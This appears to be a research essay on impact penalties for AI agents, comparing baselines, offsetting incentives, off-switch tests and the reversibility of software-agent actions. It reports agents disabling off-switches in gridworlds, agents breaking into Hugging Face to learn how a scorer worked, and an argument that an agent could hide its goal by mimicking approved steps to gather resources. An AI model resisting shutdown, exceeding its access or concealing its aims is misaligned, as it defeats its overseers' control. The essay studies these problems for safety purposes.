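The four views differ first on when to measure. The outcome-only view needs one measurement after the agent has finished, whereas the power view needs measurements while the agent is acting. For the pure reversibility view, the timing doesn't matter. On the fourth view, choosing when to measure is not enough, because people want some effects to last and others to disappear.

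The designer also has to choose a baseline. A badly chosen one can give the agent a reason to do harm it would never have done without an impact penalty.

### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in their work on relative reachability:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
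- The stepwise baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its last action.

Suppose the robot opens the door at step 1, a colleague switches on the light at step 2, and the robot picks up the parcel at step 3.

| | Door | Light | Parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world after step 3 | open | on | with the robot |
| Starting state | closed | off | on the shelf |
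| Inaction baseline | closed | on | on the shelf |
| Stepwise baseline | open | on | on the shelf |

With the starting state as the baseline, the robot's penalty includes the light, which it never touched. With the inaction baseline, the penalty covers the door and the parcel. With the stepwise baseline, it covers only the parcel, because the robot already lost reward for the door at step 1.

Turner and colleagues explain that each baseline fits a different assumption about how the world came to suit people. The starting state is a good baseline if people had already arranged everything as they wanted it. The inaction baseline is better if they had started processes that would lead to what they wanted. The stepwise baseline allows for people who keep rearranging things in response to what the agent does.

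### Interfering with other people's changes

The starting state is a poor baseline wherever the world changes by itself. Even the moving hands of a clock add to the penalty. Suppose a person opens the door at step 2 and leaves it open. With relative reachability and γ = 0.9, the open door adds 0.0475 to the robot's penalty at each step, so by step 10 the robot has accumulated 9 × 0.0475 = 0.4275 without doing anything. The robot could avoid most of this penalty by shutting the door as soon as the person opens it.

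Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, and their later paper on future tasks defines it exactly. The definition sets the task reward to zero, so that the agent receives only the impact term. The agent has an incentive to interfere if any plan then scores better than the default course of action, such as doing nothing.

They work this out for a world with two states, which we can think of as a sushi dish before and after someone has eaten it. If the agent does nothing, the person eats the dish. If it keeps removing the dish, both states stay within reach. Under the basic version of the future-tasks method, the agent interferes whenever

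F(uneaten) > (1 − γ) · F(eaten)

where F is the probability that the state will be the goal of the next task. At γ = 0.99, the agent leaves the dish alone only if the eaten dish is at least a hundred times as likely to be the next goal as the uneaten one.

The version with the inaction baseline has no such incentive. The score depends on whichever is slower, the real agent or the imaginary one, so the real agent can never score higher than it would by doing nothing. This proof covers only deterministic environments.

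Chance makes it harder to say what would have happened anyway. Suppose a person who walks into the room knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent shouldn't stop the person on the occasion when they would knock it over, and it shouldn't break the vase itself on the other nine. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the outcome should be compared with what would have happened on that particular occasion. A programmer can arrange this in a simulation by reusing the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do it outside a simulation.

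Lindner and colleagues prefer to compare probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein did, because in a chaotic world any single imagined course of events soon differs from the real one in many ways. But if a person would have broken a vase one time in ten, an agent could stop the person every time, break the vase itself one time in ten, and have no measured effect on the vase when only probabilities are compared.

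### Undoing the result of the task

The inaction baseline leads to offsetting when the agent succeeds. In an example from Turner and colleagues, a robot earns a reward for rescuing things that people have thrown away by mistake. After it rescues a vase, it incurs a penalty at every step, because the vase would have been destroyed if the robot had done nothing. The robot can end the penalty by throwing the vase away.

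The same reasoning could be disastrous on a larger scale. If an AI cures cancer, fewer people die than would have died without it. If it is penalized for deviating from the inaction baseline, it could then restore the old death rate by killing as many people as the cure saves.

Offsetting can do harm even when the original change was a mistake. Naiff and Goel point out that the inaction baseline doesn't account for damage done by the reversal, and that people may have since made decisions based on the change. If the robot opened a door last month and someone has since put a desk where the door would swing, closing it now is worse than leaving it open.

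With the stepwise baseline, these incentives mostly disappear. One step after the rescue, the baseline also contains the rescued vase, so the agent has no difference from it left to undo. Each change counts once, at the step when the agent makes it, and the agent is never penalized for doing nothing.

However, an agent could still plan the undoing in advance. It might build a machine that takes the vase off the belt when a button is pressed and later puts it back. Pressing the button earns the reward, but the vase still ends up broken, as it would have if the agent had done nothing. The stepwise baseline discourages this only through the penalties for building the machine.

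### Tests with two conveyor belts

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in two gridworlds, using the same training procedure and search for the best β as in their Box experiment. Scores again run from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the desired behaviour.

In this version of the Sushi environment, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. Knocking the dish off the belt doesn't change how long the trip takes, so the agent has no task-related reason to interfere. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the inaction and stepwise baselines, agents scored close to 1 under every deviation measure. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0 because they took the dish off the belt.

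Unreachability avoided interference with all three baselines, but this isn't evidence in its favor. The agent in this environment can never return to the starting state, so with the starting-state baseline the penalty is always at its maximum. As the blog post *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* explains, the penalty then works like a fixed deduction for each move.

In the Vase environment, the belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off, and the episode continues until step 20, which leaves time to put it back. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

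| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | pass | fail | pass |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | pass | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, discounted | pass | fail | pass |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | pass | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, counting gains too | pass | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, counting only losses | pass | mixed | pass |
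| Attainable utility, counting gains too | pass | fail | pass |

The failures all come from the inaction baseline, and in each one the agent puts the vase back on the belt. A lower β would not prevent this, because the agent loses no points for moving. Once it has its 50 points, even a tiny reduction in the penalty makes it worth putting the vase back. The mixed result surprised the researchers, who think learning probably had not settled.

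The undiscounted measures passed because taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so it has no penalty and the agent has nothing to offset. An undiscounted penalty likewise gives a robot no reason to close a door.

These experiments are good evidence that the bad incentives exist, since the agents acted on them in very simple worlds. They are weaker evidence that the stepwise baseline is safe. The agent with no penalty did nearly as well in both environments, so the tests show only whether a penalty makes things worse. The agents also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing.

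Krakovna and colleagues dropped that last assumption in their future-tasks experiments and had the agent estimate the effects of doing nothing from its own experience. When the agent also had to learn an approximation of the future-task reward, it interfered with the sushi 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with one.

### Effects that arrive later

The stepwise baseline has its own weakness, since it can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. One step later the vase is still whole, as it would be if the agent had held on to it. At the next step the baseline includes the drop, so the vase is falling there too. When the vase hits the ground, it also breaks in the baseline, and the agent receives no penalty.

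The usual repair is the one that Turner and colleagues used for the off-switch, which is to simulate inaction forward both from the state after the action and from the baseline. The vase breaks in the first simulation and stays whole in the second, so the drop has a large penalty at once. Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at a single later moment, which was step 9 in their gridworld tests, and miss anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues use a weighted average over all later moments:

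rollout value = (1 − γ) · (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

Here Vₖ is the reachability of a given state after k steps of doing nothing. The weights add up to 1, so in a world that never changes by itself, the rollout value equals the ordinary reachability.

Suppose a draught will break the pane at step 3 if the door is still open. The robot opens the door at step 1 and could close it at step 2. If both discounts are 0.9, the simulation raises the penalty for opening the door from 0.0475 to about 0.389, which is a sensible deterrent. But closing the door at step 2 then adds a penalty of about 0.045, because it changes what would have happened by default. If the robot walks away and lets the pane break, it gets no further penalty.

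| | Stepwise, with simulation | Inaction, at every step up to step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door, then close it at step 2 | 0.434 | 0.0475 |
| Open the door and let the pane break | 0.389 | 3.895 |

So the simulation gives the robot a reason not to open the door, but no reason to prevent the damage once the door is open. If the parcel is valuable enough to justify opening the door, the simulation does not protect the pane. Krakovna, posting as Vika, describes a more serious case. A car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and if nobody touches the controls afterwards, it will run a red light and hit a pedestrian. The agent receives the penalty for the collision when it accelerates, whether or not the collision happens. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, and the agent would probably lose reward for braking.

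Armstrong commented that this example shows the need for information about what things mean, since killing a pedestrian is bad while making a pigeon fly off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo either effect, and that the deviation measure should give more weight to the pedestrian. She is right that these are separate problems. A better deviation measure would not help here, because once the car has accelerated, the stepwise comparison counts the collision as no deviation.

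### What counts as doing nothing

Both the inaction and the stepwise baseline assume that doing nothing is harmless, or at least unremarkable. This is usually true for a cleaning robot, but an agent driving along a winding road will crash if it stops acting at any moment. Krakovna and colleagues note that the stepwise baseline would not penalise such an agent for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Lindner and colleagues add that the inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over a car that is already moving.

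Simulating inaction creates a similar difficulty for any action that needs a follow-up. An agent may jump because it has planned how to land, but in the simulation it does nothing after the jump and falls. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating what the agent intends to do next. For driving, the baseline could be a simple policy that follows the road, though Krakovna and colleagues think such a policy would be hard to define without reference to the task. Turner has suggested training a less capable agent to represent what should normally happen. All of these proposals need an idea of normal conduct, which has to come from the designer or from training data.

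### Three plans over ten steps

For the robot, standing still is harmless, and in the basic example nothing changes unless the robot acts. The starting state and the inaction baseline are therefore the same, and simulating inaction makes no difference, which leaves only the choice of when and how to compare. Consider three plans lasting ten steps:

- In plan A, the robot opens the door at step 1 and closes it at step 4.
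- In plan B, it opens the door at step 1 and leaves it open.
- In plan C, it breaks the pane at step 1.

The table gives the total penalty under relative reachability with γ = 0.9, before multiplying by β.

| Plan | Inaction, at every step | Stepwise | Inaction, at the end only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: open the door and close it | 3 × 0.0475 = 0.1425 | 2 × 0.0475 = 0.095 | 0 |
| B: leave the door open | 10 × 0.0475 = 0.475 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
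| C: break the pane | 10 × 0.475 = 4.75 | 0.475 | 0.475 |

In the first column, the robot loses reward for as long as the difference lasts, so it should close the door soon. In the last column, only the final state matters, so the robot loses no reward under plan A, which is consistent with the outcome-only view. Both columns rank the plans in the order most people would choose.

Plan B ranks ahead of plan A in the stepwise column. The robot loses 0.0475 for closing the door at step 4 because the baseline there is an open door, and open-door states are quicker to reach if the door is already open. The rule that removes the motive to undo good results therefore also penalises the robot for clearing up after itself. The same problem arose with the master key, where the robot lost as much for returning the key as for taking it. If the penalty compared the robot's abilities with the inaction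 baseline at every step, the robot would lose 0.4 for each step with the key and nothing after returning it.

None of the three columns gives the right penalty in every case. The first gives a door that is open for ten steps the same penalty as a pane that has been broken for one step. The last leaves out whatever happens in the meantime, including an hour without power. The stepwise penalty does have a practical advantage, because the agent needs to know only the previous state to calculate it. With the inaction baseline, the agent also needs to know the time elapsed since the start.

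### The same door with two different tasks

The best rule would reward clearing up but not offsetting. A small change to the example shows why this is difficult. Suppose the robot has to fetch a parcel on Monday, and on Tuesday somebody asks it to open the door to air the corridor. Each day it can follow plan A or plan B, and it receives its reward once, by step 3.

On Monday, opening the door is only a means to an end, so we want plan A, which closes it again afterwards. On Tuesday, the open door is the goal, so we want plan B, which leaves it open. Each plan moves the door in the same way on both days, so a penalty that depends only on what happens to the door must favour the same plan on both days, and will be wrong on one of them. The reward can't correct this, since it is the same for both plans.

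So no penalty of this kind can reward clearing up without also rewarding offsetting. The agent needs some information about the task to tell instrumental effects from the results it was meant to achieve.

Krakovna proposes rewarding every state in which the task remains done. Combined with the inaction baseline, this is one way to supply the information. On Monday, the robot earns as much with the door closed as with it open, so it closes the door to reduce the penalty. On Tuesday, it earns r for each step the door stays open and loses 0.0475β, so it leaves the door open if r is more than 0.0475β.

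Lindner and colleagues have three objections to this repair:

- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects of the finished task. If on a windy Tuesday the open door leads to a broken pane, the robot loses 0.475β per step. With r between 0.0475β and 0.475β it would close the door in time, but with a higher r it would let the pane break.
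- Many tasks have no state in which they are finished, and the agent earns its reward bit by bit.
- An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a new reason to avoid being switched off.

The first objection shows that the method depends on choosing r well. The acceptable range is wide in this example because the upper limit is ten times the lower one, but it would be narrower if the wanted effect and the side effect were closer in size.

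Krakovna offers another solution in her post for cases where the designer can't change the reward in this way. The inaction baseline restarts from the current state whenever the agent receives a reward. This works for the vase, because the new baseline contains the rescued vase, and it also works on Tuesday. But it depends on the agent clearing up before it receives the reward. If the robot delivers Monday's parcel at step 3, the new baseline includes the open door, and the robot is better off leaving it open.

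Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise based on time. The agent plans for a fixed number of steps, compares the result with doing nothing over that period, and then begins a new period from the state it has reached. This gives it a reason to undo its effects within a period, but not to reverse changes made long ago, which people may have come to rely on.

The next table gives the penalties for plans A and B under these two rules, with the earlier ones for comparison.

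| Rule | Plan A: close the door | Plan B: leave it open | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction, at every step | 0.1425 | 0.475 | closing |
| Stepwise | 0.095 | 0.0475 | leaving open |
| Inaction, restarted at the reward (step 3) | 0.475 | 0.1425 | leaving open |
| Inaction, in periods of five steps | 0.1425 | 0.2375 | closing |
| Inaction, in periods of three steps | 0.285 | 0.1425 | leaving open |

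The length of the period determines which plan the robot chooses. The robot can finish with the door and close it in five steps, but not in three. On Tuesday the five-step rule gives the wrong answer, though Naiff and Goel think undoing a good result within a short time may not be too bad. The penalty also misses effects that occur after the period ends.

Lindner and colleagues propose an approach based on cause and effect instead. If the designer has a diagram of which events cause which, the agent should not interfere with anything that follows from the goal state, because it is a consequence of the task, but may undo anything else. The robot may therefore close the door on Monday, when the open door is a cause of the parcel's arrival, but not on Tuesday, when the open door is the goal and the fresh air follows from it. This approach matches the distinction between means and ends better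 than any rule based on time. But it requires a correct diagram, and they leave open how to extend it to tasks without a goal state. It would also protect the harmful consequences of a finished task, such as the copying machines in the pink-car example.

For simple tasks with a clear finished state, rewarding that state and keeping the inaction baseline seems the most workable choice. This is much less reliable for a task like curing cancer. An AI rewarded for every step at which nobody has a tumour would still get that reward after killing healthy people to restore the old death rate. The designer would also have to reward the patients' survival, and as Lindner and colleagues point out, nobody can list every consequence that makes a complex task worth doing.

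## Whether a reversible effect will in fact be undone

An agent may be able to undo an effect and still never do so. It may break down first, its operators may switch it off, or undoing the effect may take more resources than anyone wants to spend.

Suppose again that the robot cuts the building's power for an hour and then restores it. At any time in that hour, the robot could restore the power by flicking a switch, which takes one step. If a step lasts a minute and γ is 0.99, the reachability of the starting state is 0.99 throughout the hour. We can read γ as the chance that the robot keeps working for another minute, so the measure includes only the risk of a breakdown during the minute it takes to flick the switch. But the robot plans to wait an hour, and the chance that it will still be working then is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55.

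Whether an effect will in fact be undone can decide whether an action is worth taking. In the two-period example, an action that we could undo without loss was worth +1 on average, while a permanent one was worth −2. If undoing it succeeds only with probability p, the action is worth 3p − 2 on average, which is positive only when p is above two thirds. At p = 0.55 the action is worth −0.35, although a reachability measure would rate it as almost perfectly reversible.

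It also matters who can undo the effect. The formula for reachability uses the best plan available to the agent, but others may not have the agent's abilities. Suppose the robot pushes a heavy cabinet in front of the fire exit. It can push the cabinet back in a minute, so the reachability of a clear exit is 0.99. If nobody else in the building can move the cabinet, the reachability for them is 0, and once someone switches the robot off, it is 0 for everyone.

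### Plans that people can call off

Yudkowsky proposes that an agent should make abortable plans, which people can call off at any point with little net effect on the world. In his pink-car example, suppose the AI has begun to build the self-copying machines. If its operators press a shutdown button, the AI stops acting, but the machines it has already built carry on. If the plan is abortable, the AI has designed the machines so that a single instruction makes them and all their copies destroy themselves.

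Before the AI builds the first machine, it has to ensure that at every later point, the steps it has already taken and the steps for calling off the plan would together have little impact. Switching the AI off does not impose this condition, because it only stops the AI from adding to what it has already started.

In an early list of requirements for impact measures, Turner asked for a stricter rule, a high penalty for any plan that would have a large impact if someone disabled the agent halfway through. His example is "juggling bombs", which we would hardly call low-impact just because the juggler is good at it. People may need to switch an agent off, and they can't safely do so if its plans are harmless only when complete. Such plans are also more likely to go wrong when a single step fails. Turner no longer endorses the list as a way of grading impact measures, but these two reasons don't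 depend on the rest of it.

The earlier draught example shows how the two requirements differ. The robot opens the door at step 1 and intends to close it at step 2. If the door is open at step 3, the draught breaks the pane. The table gives the relative reachability penalty for the final state before multiplying by β, with γ = 0.9 and assuming that somebody with the robot's abilities could take over afterwards.

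| Plan | The robot finishes | Someone calls off the plan after step 1 | Someone switches off the robot after step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door, then close it | 0 | 0 | 0.475 |
| Hold open a door that a spring pulls shut | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk through the pane | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 |

The plan in the first row is abortable, because the robot can close the door as soon as it gets the instruction. But the plan fails Turner's requirement, because the door stays open if the robot stops. If a spring closed the door, the plan would meet both requirements.

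Some tasks can't meet Turner's requirement. A surgeon cannot safely vanish in the middle of an operation, nor a pilot in the middle of a flight, though the surgeon can close the wound and the pilot can land early. An agent doing this kind of work could have an abortable plan, but Turner's rule would penalize it heavily whatever it did. However, an abort relies on the agent to act correctly, and people may be stopping it because it is malfunctioning. A spring or something like it is therefore safer where one is available.

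Turner's requirement is also easier to build into a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues define inaction to have the same effect as switching the agent off for that step, so a stepwise penalty that simulates inaction after each action estimates what would happen if someone switched the agent off at that moment. A bomb in the air explodes in the simulation, so the agent receives a large penalty as soon as it throws one. A penalty that applied only at the end would be zero for a juggler who caught every bomb. However, as with the accelerating car, the stepwise penalty adds nothing further if the agent then fails to catch the bomb.

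### Whether the agent lets people stop it

A plan that is safe to interrupt doesn't help if the agent prevents the interruption. In the off-switch gridworld of Turner and colleagues, the agent left the switch alone only if their penalty counted gains as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues ran the same test with other combinations of baseline and deviation measure. The table combines the results, and a pass means that the agent left the switch alone.

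| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | pass | pass | not tested |
| Relative reachability, counting only losses | pass | fail | not tested |
| Relative reachability, counting gains too | pass | pass | not tested |
| Attainable utility, counting only losses | pass | fail | fail |
| Attainable utility, counting gains too | disputed | pass | pass |

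The inaction column follows from our robot's reachabilities for the four states of the door and pane. These are 1, 0, 0 and 0 if it lets someone switch it off, and 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.81 if it removes the switch. A penalty that counts only losses is therefore zero. One that also counts gains is (0 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.81) / 4, or about 0.65, which is more than the penalty for breaking the pane.

With the starting state as the baseline, even the penalties that count only losses kept the agent from disabling the switch. Krakovna and colleagues think this is probably because disabling it is irreversible. But in Turner and colleagues' experiments, an attainable utility agent with this baseline disabled the switch unless the penalty weight, λ, was above 1. The choice of weights may explain the disagreement, since Turner and colleagues used a λ of 0.67, while Krakovna and colleagues could choose weights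 as high as 300. If so, the baseline protects the switch only when the penalty is heavily weighted.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation but adjusts λ while the agent is running instead of fixing it in advance. The method has a statistical guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This guarantee is useful when people can correct mistakes afterwards, but it is less reassuring for an off-switch, because people may be unable to correct an agent once it has disabled the switch.

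The test is also narrow. Krakovna and colleagues note that counting gains did not have the same benefit in another gridworld, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. So the result depends partly on how the programmer represents being switched off. And because the episode ends when the switch works, the test doesn't show what happens to anything the agent has left half finished, and an agent could pass even if stopping it partway through a task would cause serious harm.

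### Kinds of undoing in software

The same questions arise for agents that use software tools. An agent may have sent a message, booked a flight or changed a database by the time its user notices a mistake. Waghmare and Sufi sort such actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each.

| Class | What someone can do afterwards | Example | What the agent may do |
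|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | There is nothing to undo | Reading a file | Act freely |
| Restorable | Bring back the earlier state exactly | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | Reach an acceptable state at a known cost | Booking a ticket with a cancellation fee | Ask, or spend from an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | Recover only with another person's help or without a limit on the effort | Changing who has access to an account | Ask every time |
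| Irreversible | Neither take the effect back nor make up for it | Sending private data to an outsider | Never act on its own |

The four classes in *Revisable by Design* are similar, but they leave out the one for actions that are hard to recover from. Kang and colleagues use five levels, which separate inverses that always work from those that work only while some condition holds, and actions that use something up from actions that affect the outside world.

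The schemes can classify the same ordinary action differently. In *Revisable by Design*, a sent email is compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the agent can delete the message later, because the recipient may already have read it. Both classifications are reasonable, since a correction is enough for a wrong meeting time but can't make a leaked medical record private again. The right class for an email therefore depends on its content and on what the people involved care about, as Armstrong argued about the bucket.

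### What undoing costs

*Revisable by Design* defines the burden of undoing an action as what the compensation requires plus the work that the agent has to throw away. The paper argues that a better model cannot avoid the first part, but this follows almost directly from the paper's definitions. Its experiment is more informative because it measures how much the choice of what to undo matters.

The agent ran on the model DeepSeek-V3 and had to plan an event, arrange travel or publish a report in 12 to 15 steps with simulated tools. Partway through, the user gave new instructions that contradicted something the agent had already done. In one run, the user changed an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue. Another model then scored the result from 1 to 5. Each row of the table gives averages over 144 runs.

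| Response to the new instructions | Score | Finished steps thrown away | Steps spent undoing or compensating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 1.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow them, but undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Undo from the first conflicting step onwards | 3.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.44 |
| Know them from the beginning | 3.79 | 0 | 0 |

Undoing everything discarded almost fifteen times as much work as undoing from the first conflict, and the difference in quality between the two was too small to be reliable. Returning to the starting state, which unreachability rewards, may therefore undo much more than the user needs.

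Even the better of the two methods scored about 0.6 below an agent that knew the final instructions from the beginning. Acting early and correcting later therefore seems to lead to worse results, even if the agent can undo or compensate for the actions that caused the conflict. Some of the gap may come from the longer and more confusing record the model had to work with after a change of plan. The tools were simulated and labelled by how reversible they were, so the experiment tests the choice of what to undo more than whether undo functions work in practice.

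### Three conditions for an exact undo

According to Waghmare and Sufi, undoing an effect exactly requires a complete record, the authority to restore it and no outside witnesses. Each condition can fail while the other two hold.

- If the robot tidies a desk without first taking a photograph, it may be able to move every sheet of paper and still not know where each one belongs.
- An agent may have a complete log of the permissions it removed from a colleague's account and still need an administrator to restore them.
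- An agent can delete a public post and recover the old page exactly, but it can't make readers forget the post.

Someone has to record the earlier state before the agent changes it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories and run for long periods, reports that developers rarely prepare for this. It separates three things an agent might have to reverse: a fact in its own memory, a half-finished job, and an effect that has reached the outside world, such as a payment. Of the abilities the survey looked for, reversing any of these was the rarest, and reversing outside effects was rarer still.

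One reason a reversible effect may not be undone is that the agent would have to record, each time it acts, which stored facts led to the action. Suppose an agent finds out in June that someone planted a false supplier address in its memory in March. In most of the systems the survey covers, the agent would have no list of the orders it placed because of that address, so it could not start correcting them.

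The other two conditions are hardest to meet when an agent affects someone else's systems. Such effects can be large even when the agent's aim is narrow. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, apparently to understand how the test's scorer worked.

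### When an undo erases someone else's work

In the tests with text files and SQLite, a small database program, an undo erased a colleague's later work. This can happen even if the agent met all three conditions when it acted. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in Git, which stores a project's history as a chain of saved versions called commits. In each case, they also tried an undo that first checks whether anything has changed since the agent acted.

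| What the agent did | What someone did next | Simple undo | Undo with a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited a file | Edited another paragraph | Erased the later edit (4 of 4) | Stopped and kept the later edit (4 of 4) |
| Edited a file | Edited the same line | Erased the later edit (4 of 4) | Stopped and kept the later edit (4 of 4) |
| Made a Git commit | Added another commit | Removed the later commit and left the agent's (2 of 2) | Stopped and kept the later commit (2 of 2) |
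| Created a database table | Added a row to it | Deleted the row (2 of 2) | Stopped and kept the row (2 of 2) |

The Git result is the worst of these, because the undo removed the wrong change. The command moves a project back by one commit, so it undoes the agent's mistake only if that was the last commit. Once a colleague had added a commit, the command removed that commit from the project's current history and left the agent's mistake in place. The colleague's file was still on the disk, so the work was not completely lost, but somebody would have had to notice and add it again.

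The check protected the later work every time, but only by leaving the agent's change in place. Merging the changes does better when the edits are in separate paragraphs. A more selective undo also worked in the database when the agent had changed a single value and the program had saved the old one. It restored the old value while keeping a later change to another row, and did nothing if someone had since changed the same row.

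But a merge has limits. Restoring a saved copy brings back the starting state, which is one baseline used in impact measures. Merging aims for something closer to another, the inaction baseline, which is the file as it would be if the agent had done nothing and the colleague had still made an edit. This is easy to work out when the two edits are in separate paragraphs. But if the colleague has rewritten the agent's own sentence, nobody knows what the colleague would have written without it, so a person has to decide.

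The new row in the database is harder to protect. Switching from the starting-state baseline to the inaction baseline would not help, because without the agent there would have been no table to put the row in. The row needs protecting because somebody wants it, and neither baseline contains that information.

An effect can become harder to undo while the agent does nothing. A new database table is easy to delete a minute after it is created, but a year later half the company may depend on it. An agent that puts off undoing a mistake is relying on nobody having used the result, which becomes less likely the longer it waits.

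### How the same action can be reversible or not

Even when nobody else had changed anything, recovery depended on details that an agent might not know. Undoing an ordinary Git commit restored everything that Waghmare and Sufi measured. If the user was merging two versions of the project, the same command restored the files but lost the three markers that record a merge in progress. Git also lets a user prepare some edits for the next commit and leave others out. After the agent cancelled such a selection, preparing the file again included all of its edits, so the user's selection was lost.

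The database results were similar. Deleting a newly created table usually returned the database to its original state, but if the table had numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table stayed behind. This leftover is harmless, and few people would say the undo had failed, but it shows why the researchers call creating a table compensable rather than exactly restorable. The database's rollback command for cancelling changes did nothing here, because the tool had already made a changed value permanent before reporting the change.

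The browser experiment shows most clearly how much recovery depends on preparation. An agent closes a tab containing an unfinished draft, and someone then tries to get the draft back. The table shows how much of it they recovered.

| How the page saves the draft | Reopen the tab (Chromium, Firefox) | Reopen the tab (Safari) | Visit the address again (all three) | Restart the browser (Chromium, Firefox) |
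|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, no saving | all | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Plain text box, saved after the first edit only | all | first edit | first edit | first edit |
| Plain text box, saved after every change | all | all | all | all |
| Rich-text editor, no saving | nothing | nothing | nothing | not tested |

If the page saved every change on the user's computer, the whole draft came back by every route in the table, though not when Chromium or Firefox restarted with a different user profile. If the page saved nothing, the outcome depended on the browser, the kind of text box and whether the user thought to reopen the closed tab. So the effect of closing a tab can range from exactly restorable to irreversible, and the web page's designer often determines where it falls before the agent acts.

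These were all small tests. The file experiment used four versions of a short text, the Git and database experiments used two, and each browser case used two drafts. The researchers repeated the Git, database and browser tests on the same material and got the same results. The second person acted only after the agent had finished, so the tests did not cover someone typing while the undo was running, which could make matters worse.

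### How far to trust a label

An agent can't run an experiment before every action, so it has to rely on labels that somebody wrote in advance. Waghmare and Sufi drafted their labels with the help of AI. Sufi then reviewed a sample that included all 31 tools the draft called restorable. He kept that label for only one and moved 15 to compensable, 10 to hard to recover and 5 to irreversible.

We can't conclude that 30 of the 31 labels were wrong, because at least one of the AI suggestions he worked from overlooked something the tool could do. The two sets of labels also made different assumptions. For example, a change that sends an automatic notification may count as restorable if we consider only the change itself, but not if we also consider whether somebody has read the notification. Still, the label that held up worst was "restorable", which would let an agent change things without asking.

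Many tools also come with labels from their developers. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a developer mark a tool as read-only or destructive. According to the standard, these marks are unreliable unless their source is trustworthy. Developers also cannot use them to show that someone can make up for an effect at a cost. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the marks into their own classes, the results differed from their draft labels for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. For 61 of these 118 tools, the difference would have changed whether the agent had to ask for permission.

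Kang and colleagues also rely on labels. They describe the undo sequence that their gate finds as a hypothesis, because the gate never carries it out to check whether it works.

One of their follow-up tests raises doubts about whether searching for a way to undo each action helped. On the airline tasks, they let the gate approve only actions labelled as having an exact inverse that always works. No airline tool had that label, so the gate refused nearly everything that would have changed a booking. The average reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full gate. Each version had its own baseline run, and the margins of error overlap, so we can't say which was better. But the gate may have helped this model only by stopping it from acting.

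## What subgoals reveal about the final effect

A supervisor usually sees an agent partway through its work and can prevent lasting harm only by recognising what the agent is trying to do. Suppose the robot has just taken the caretaker's master key. The supervisor doesn't know why the robot took it and has to decide whether to let the robot continue.

### Many goals share the same steps

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the theory of goal-directed agents, argued in 2022 that useful subgoals reveal little about their supergoals, the further goals that they serve. The key helps with so many tasks that someone who sees the robot take it learns little about which task the robot is pursuing.

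Suppose 1 robot in 100 is a thief. A thief takes the key with probability 0.95 and an honest robot with probability 0.9. Seeing a robot take the key raises the chance that it is a thief only from 1% to about 1.1%. If the robot then opens the cash box, which a thief does with probability 0.9 and an honest robot with probability 0.01, the chance rises to about 49%. But by then little time is left to stop the theft.

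Benson-Tilsen accepts that a step can reveal something about its purpose. A step that harms a goal is evidence that the agent does not have that goal, so a robot that props open an outside door in January is probably not trying to keep the corridor warm. The exact form of the resource an agent acquires can also be a clue. A traveller who changes a few hundred dollars into local currency is probably planning small purchases nearby.

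That kind of evidence disappears when resources are interchangeable. If an agent can easily turn one currency into another, or heat into electricity, it can collect whatever is easiest to get and convert it later. Agents also have a reason to make resources more interchangeable, as people have done with energy and computing power, so this evidence may become scarcer over time.

An observer is also more likely to see a shared subgoal than a list of all subgoals would suggest. Benson-Tilsen compares this to waiting for a bus. If buses come at random, six minutes apart on average, only about 37% of the gaps are longer than six minutes, but about 74% of passengers arrive during one of them, because more people arrive during a long gap. Similarly, suppose ten robots each have the subgoal of getting the master key and another subgoal specific to their task. Only 1 of the 11 different subgoals is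 shared, but it accounts for 10 of the 20 cases in which an observer could see a robot pursuing a subgoal.

The argument matters most for ambitious goals, because most of the work towards them may be preparation. Benson-Tilsen asks how close an agent could get to an arbitrary goal by taking only steps that many other agents would take. He doesn't know, but suspects it could get quite close, since much of the difficulty is finding the right ideas, and good ideas are useful for many purposes. An agent could also hide its goal deliberately. It could copy the steps of an agent its supervisors would approve of until it had the resources it wanted, and then use them for something else. He says he worked out this part of the argument less thoroughly than the rest.

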